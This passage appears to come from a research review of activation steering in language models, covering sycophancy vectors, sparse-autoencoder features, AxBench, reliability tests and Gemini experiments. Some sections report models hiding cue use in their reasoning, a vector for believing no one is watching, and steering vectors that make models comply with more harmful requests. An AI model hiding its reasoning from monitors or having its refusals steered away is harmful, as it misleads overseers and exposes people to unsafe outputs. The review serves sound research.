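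Even sycophantic agreement may not have a single internal representation in every model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares a vector for giving in on facts with one for giving in on opinions. In a Gemma model, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each steered the other's behaviour about as well as its own. In a Llama model, the similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, compared with 19 for the fact vector.

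Small changes to the example texts still help. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three difference-in-means vectors for giving in to a user's objection. The best one came from pairs of replies with an explicit phrase added to each, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" in one and "I disagree" in the other. This is close to ActAdd's original advice on choosing a contrast pair.

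### Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder

All of these vectors start from a behaviour chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions first, and the user then works out what they mean. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

The first step is to record the model's activations on a large body of text and train the autoencoder to reproduce them. An encoder turns each activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

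h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The constant *b* and the directions d₁, d₂ and so on are the same for every text. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the feature values, so the network learns to use few features at a time. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Sonnet's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

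The user next chooses a feature, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. One feature, for example, responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. Finally, the user multiplies the feature's direction by a coefficient and adds it to the model's activations, as in ActAdd. The vector comes from dictionary learning, a separate line of research that goes back to work by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s on how the brain might encode images.

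Templeton's team used a variant called clamping, which sets the chosen feature to a fixed value α and keeps everything else, including the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The other terms cancel, leaving

h → h + (α − f) d

where *f* is the feature's current value and *d* its direction. Clamping is therefore an addition whose coefficient varies from token to token. Where the feature is inactive, *f* is zero and the formula becomes plain activation addition.

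When the team clamped the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also found a feature for sycophantic praise. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", the unsteered model replied that the saying was old. With the feature clamped to five times its maximum, the model called the user "an unmatched genius".

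*Scaling Monosemanticity* cites both ActAdd and CAA, and ActAdd's co-author Monte MacDiarmid is one of its authors and contributed steering examples. The paper also includes a comparison that bears on ActAdd's claim that one contrast pair is enough. For a few concepts, the team subtracted the activations for negative examples from those for positive ones, using the same few examples they had used to find the feature. In most cases the vector failed to steer Sonnet as intended, even where the feature succeeded. They cautioned that the result might not hold for vectors made from larger datasets.

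### AxBench and the replies to it

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) supplied those larger datasets. They tested steering on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from labels that language models had written for the features of published autoencoders. For most other methods, they generated 144 training examples per concept.

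The steered model then answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. For each steering method and concept, the team chose the strength that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

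| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 | Average over four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning (LoReFT) | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Finetuning (LoRA) | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

(ReFT-r1 is the team's own method, which uses gradient descent to train one direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.)

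Difference in means and SAE features both used plain activation addition, so the gap between their scores comes from the vectors. ReFT-r1 also adds a single vector, and its much higher score suggests that addition can work much better with a trained direction. Training the direction departs from ActAdd, whose selling point was that it needed no optimization. Prompting gained far more from the larger model than any steering method did.

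Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels contributed to the low SAE scores, since the labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract meanings. A feature that activates on a concept may also do little to make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) proposes an "output score" to identify features that affect the text. Selecting features this way nearly tripled the SAE scores on AxBench and, at layer 31 of the larger model, raised them above those of the other methods that edit activations.

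Such filters raise the average partly by dropping concepts whose features steer badly, and they don't always help. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares the average performance of filters as they keep more or fewer concepts. At layer 20 of the 2B model, its own filter beat the output score by 30.5% and no filtering by 23.2%, which implies that the output score did slightly worse than no filtering.

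Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics. They ran posts from the forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched each feature to the tags users had given the posts. They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. They also clamped features instead of adding a fixed amount, worked at different layers, and used autoencoders with fewer active features.

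On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA finetuning but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also say they chose a strength for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all. But in AxBench, Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept, so this choice can't explain the improvement.

The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. AxBench measured how well a feature steers when a user picks it by its published label. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated that test with 100 random features and got similarly low scores. They then showed that some features steer much better when a user selects and labels them carefully.

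Their claim that SAEs can beat simple baselines is harder to assess because they took the scores for LoRA and difference in means from AxBench and did not rerun those methods on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the old labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier, so the other baselines might have improved too.

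## Tests of reliability and generalization

Rimsky and colleagues reported CAA's results as averages over many questions, and most other early work on steering vectors did the same. An average can rise even when steering backfires on a large share of inputs. Researchers had also mostly tested each vector on the kind of question they had used to make it. Anyone using a vector in practice would want to know how it works on individual inputs and on unfamiliar ones.

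### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of both properties. The team made CAA vectors for 40 behaviours, where Rimsky's team had tried seven. Most came from sets of 1,000 questions written by a language model, each set about a political view, a moral theory, a personality trait or an attitude to AI. The team steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B.

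Their measure starts from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For each question they computed

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

where y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y₋ is the other one. They did this at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the *steerability*. A slope of 1 means that raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 2.7. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

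For every behaviour, the slope varied widely across questions and was negative for some. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

Some of this variation had nothing to do with the behaviour. The team had balanced the examples so that the intended answer was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". Even so, the vector for accepting a neutral new goal worked better when the intended answer was "B", while a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was "A". Vectors also tended to steer better towards "Yes" than towards "No". Recalibrating the model can correct a tendency to answer "A" that shifts m by a fixed amount, but not this bias, which changes the slope. For many behaviours, most of the variation remained unexplained.

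The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. But the correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, so steering could still work much better in one model than in the other. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found large variation.

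Tan's team also tested steering with changed prompts, adding an instruction to the system prompt or in front of the question. One instruction, used with a vector meant to make the model believe that nobody is watching it, was "You believe you are being watched by humans". Behaviours that steered well with the ordinary prompt usually still did, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. Vectors also carried over less well when the instruction had changed the unsteered model's answers more, though these correlations were weak (−0.26 and −0.46). This could be a problem for developers, who usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

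All of this evidence concerns averaged vectors. A single multiple-choice pair would be even more exposed to the letter bias, because nothing in it separates the behaviour from the letter. ActAdd avoids this problem because its pairs were phrases such as "Love" and "Hate". Every test also used multiple-choice questions, which had been a poor guide to CAA's effect on free text, so the results, whether successes or failures, may not carry over to free text.

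### Why an average direction can fail

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, posted online in February 2026, Braun (2025) looked in the activations for the cause of unreliable steering. Braun repeated the test on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 of the same datasets and 250 contrast pairs per vector. Steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

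A CAA vector is the average of the activation differences from a set of questions. Braun found that the vector steers more reliably when those differences point in similar directions.

| Question | Activation difference | Cosine similarity to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 0.96 |
| 2 | (5, −1) | 0.79 |
| 3 | (−4, 3) | −0.45 |

The average is a good substitute for the first two differences, but it points partly against the third. If the answer to question 3 depends on how far the activation moves along (−4, 3), adding (2, 1) makes the intended answer less likely. A vector made from a single pair can do worse than the average, since one made from question 3 alone would move the activations for both other questions in the wrong direction.

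Braun measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between the differences and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. Disagreement also shortens the vector, because opposing differences cancel. In the most steerable datasets a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, those ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. The relative spread of the lengths was similar in more and less steerable datasets, so the problem seems to be the vector's direction rather than the choice of coefficient.

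A second predictor is how well the vector separates the activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun measured each activation's position along the vector and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions for intended and opposite answers, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances. A higher d′ means less overlap between the two groups, and it went with more reliable steering. Braun got similar results with directions from two trained classifiers. That check adds little, because each classifier had 4,096 numbers with which to separate 1,000 examples, enough to separate almost any two groups.

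Rewriting the contrast pairs did not help much. Braun compared seven ways of writing them, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors differed in direction, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but each of the seven methods moved between 29% and 43% of answers opposite to the intended direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, an earlier paper from the same project, also found that no method was clearly best.

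Braun concludes that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction, in which case no fixed vector could control them reliably. This would limit the ActAdd paper's claim that models represent concepts as linear directions. But the evidence is a correlation in one model, and finding seven unreliable vectors doesn't rule out a more reliable one. In AxBench, a single direction trained by gradient descent steered much better than one computed as a difference in means.

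The thesis also casts doubt on using a single pair. Vectors made from 5 to 30 randomly chosen pairs varied widely, and most datasets needed about 150 pairs before the vector stabilized. When the pairs contrasted two instructions instead of two answer letters, ten were usually enough. Such pairs are closer to what ActAdd uses, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable at steering. CAA users can use Braun's two measures to discard a bad vector before using it. ActAdd users can't, because they have only one difference and no others to compare it with.

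### Steering a model's reasoning

More recent tests use models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading the chain of thought, but this works only if it is faithful, meaning that it discloses what led to the answer. In July 2026, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues tested whether steering could make chains of thought more faithful, in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

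They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the cue. Their main vector was the difference in means between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that didn't. They added it at every token the model generated.

Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in Google's Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models, and even there the increase depended on the questions. It had almost no effect in Gemma 3 4B and small, inconsistent effects in Qwen 3.5 9B.

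| Questions given to Gemma 3 12B | Change in the share of answers mentioning the cue |
|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | +0.26 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | +0.10 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), four cues combined | +0.07 |

The GPQA figure comes mostly from one cue, an improper insider tip. The gain was 0.18 for that cue and at most 0.06 for each of the other three. These gains are also net of reversals like those Tan's team found. With the professor cue on GPQA, 22% of answers began to mention the cue under steering, but 16% stopped mentioning it.

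On MMLU, steering also cut hidden cue use, the share of cue-matching answers whose reasoning did not mention the cue, from 0.31 to 0.05. The model chose the cued answer about as often as before (0.35, up from 0.32), so the vector seems to have increased disclosure of the cue and not reliance on it. The drop is large, but the test had at most 165 questions and the model followed the cue on about a third of them, so each rate is based on roughly 40 to 60 answers.

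Where steering worked, the source of the vector hardly mattered. A vector made with one cue or question set worked about as well on another as the vector made for that one. Four ways of building the vector also gave similar gains on MMLU, between 0.24 and 0.28, and one of them used template texts instead of the model's own reasoning. The failures are therefore evidence against adding any fixed vector in these settings, more than against a particular way of making one. The best defence of steering is that the team may have used the wrong layers. They chose each setting's layer using probes that had overfitted their training data, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that this was a weak criterion.

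A vector from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2026) had broader success. The researchers inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. The models often carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models did this 55% to 78% of the time.

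To isolate this hidden correction, the team recorded activations while the models wrote correct final answers, some after sound reasoning and some after corrupted reasoning. The *critique vector* is the average activation after corrupted reasoning minus the average after sound reasoning.

The vector came from grade-school problems but also helped on other tasks. Adding it improved mistake detection by 5% on ProcessBench, which includes Olympiad-level maths. On the logic tasks of BIG-Bench Mistake, it raised the share of mistakes that Qwen3 4B caught from 52% to 56%. Adding it also helped the models recover from mistakes inserted into MATH500, a harder set of maths problems, while subtracting it made recovery less likely.

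The benefit was small on problems without inserted mistakes. No model solved more than two extra problems out of 30 in either year of the AIME maths competition, and two of the four models did slightly worse on one of the other benchmarks. Phan and colleagues suggest that adding the same vector at every step can make a model revise work already correct.

This is good evidence that an averaged vector can generalize, though it doesn't test single pairs. It also fits Braun's account, in which well-separated activations predict reliable steering, since a probe trained on GSM8K distinguished the two kinds of activation almost perfectly on MATH500 as well.

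### Side effects on refusal

A vector that works as intended can also change other behavior. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues applied CAA vectors for various traits to six chat models and measured how the models handled harmful and harmless requests. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusal, but they changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. Some made a model safer and others made it less safe, and the name of the trait was a poor predictor of which would happen. Of two vectors examined more closely, one made models refuse more harmless requests and the other made them refuse fewer.

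The side effect depended on how much a vector overlapped with the model's refusal direction, the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, the overlap strongly predicted the change in safety. When the team removed the overlapping part from each vector, the average side effect in those five models shrank by only about 15% to 25%, perhaps because refusal involves more than one direction, as Joad and colleagues' work also suggests.

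Any fixed vector could have such an overlap, including one made from a single pair. Turner's team could not have noticed it in GPT-2-XL, which was not trained to refuse requests. Developers can, however, measure the overlap before they use a vector. Li and colleagues did not compare steering with prompts or finetuning aimed at the same traits, so these might disturb refusal just as much.

### Trained vectors and better prompts

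Turner and Mark Kurzeja later tested steering on a commercial model at Google DeepMind. CAA had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. They therefore used BiDPO, which trains the vector by gradient descent to make correct answers more likely when it is added and less likely when it is subtracted.

With 256 training questions from TruthfulQA, the vector raised the score of the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 16 points, while putting the same questions in the prompt as examples raised it by only 4. After Google updated Gemini 1.5, the vector still raised the score from 75% to 92.6%, but 256 examples in the prompt now gave 95%, and finetuning did at least as well. The steered model's free-form answers were slightly better than the unsteered model's before the update and slightly worse after it.

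The team's TruthfulQA results bear on the claim that a single pair is enough. On the benchmark's first version, a vector trained for one step on one question raised the score by 10.5 points and lowered MMLU by only 1. On the updated version, the team could no longer get a statistically significant gain from one question. They also found that an apparent improvement on another benchmark, HaluEval, came from a data error that had reversed the correct answers.

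Turner called the outcome "largely negative" and said that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had been more sceptical of steering, had predicted it better. In a comment, Turner recalled admitting, "I guess I was wrong to be excited about this particular research direction."

These results weaken the case for replacing prompting with a fixed vector, even a trained one. The vector's gain on TruthfulQA did not shrink after the update, but prompting overtook it because the new models benefited much more from examples in the prompt. Those examples do take up space that a vector saves. Turner and Kurzeja also came to doubt that TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions measure truthfulness, which makes both the earlier and later results harder to interpret.

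In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues made eight steering vectors to reduce social biases, such as those about age, gender and race, and tuned them on a bias test called BBQ. The vectors beat prompting in every comparison. Their average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, but on two other tests it was smaller, at 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias and only 1% on StereoSet.
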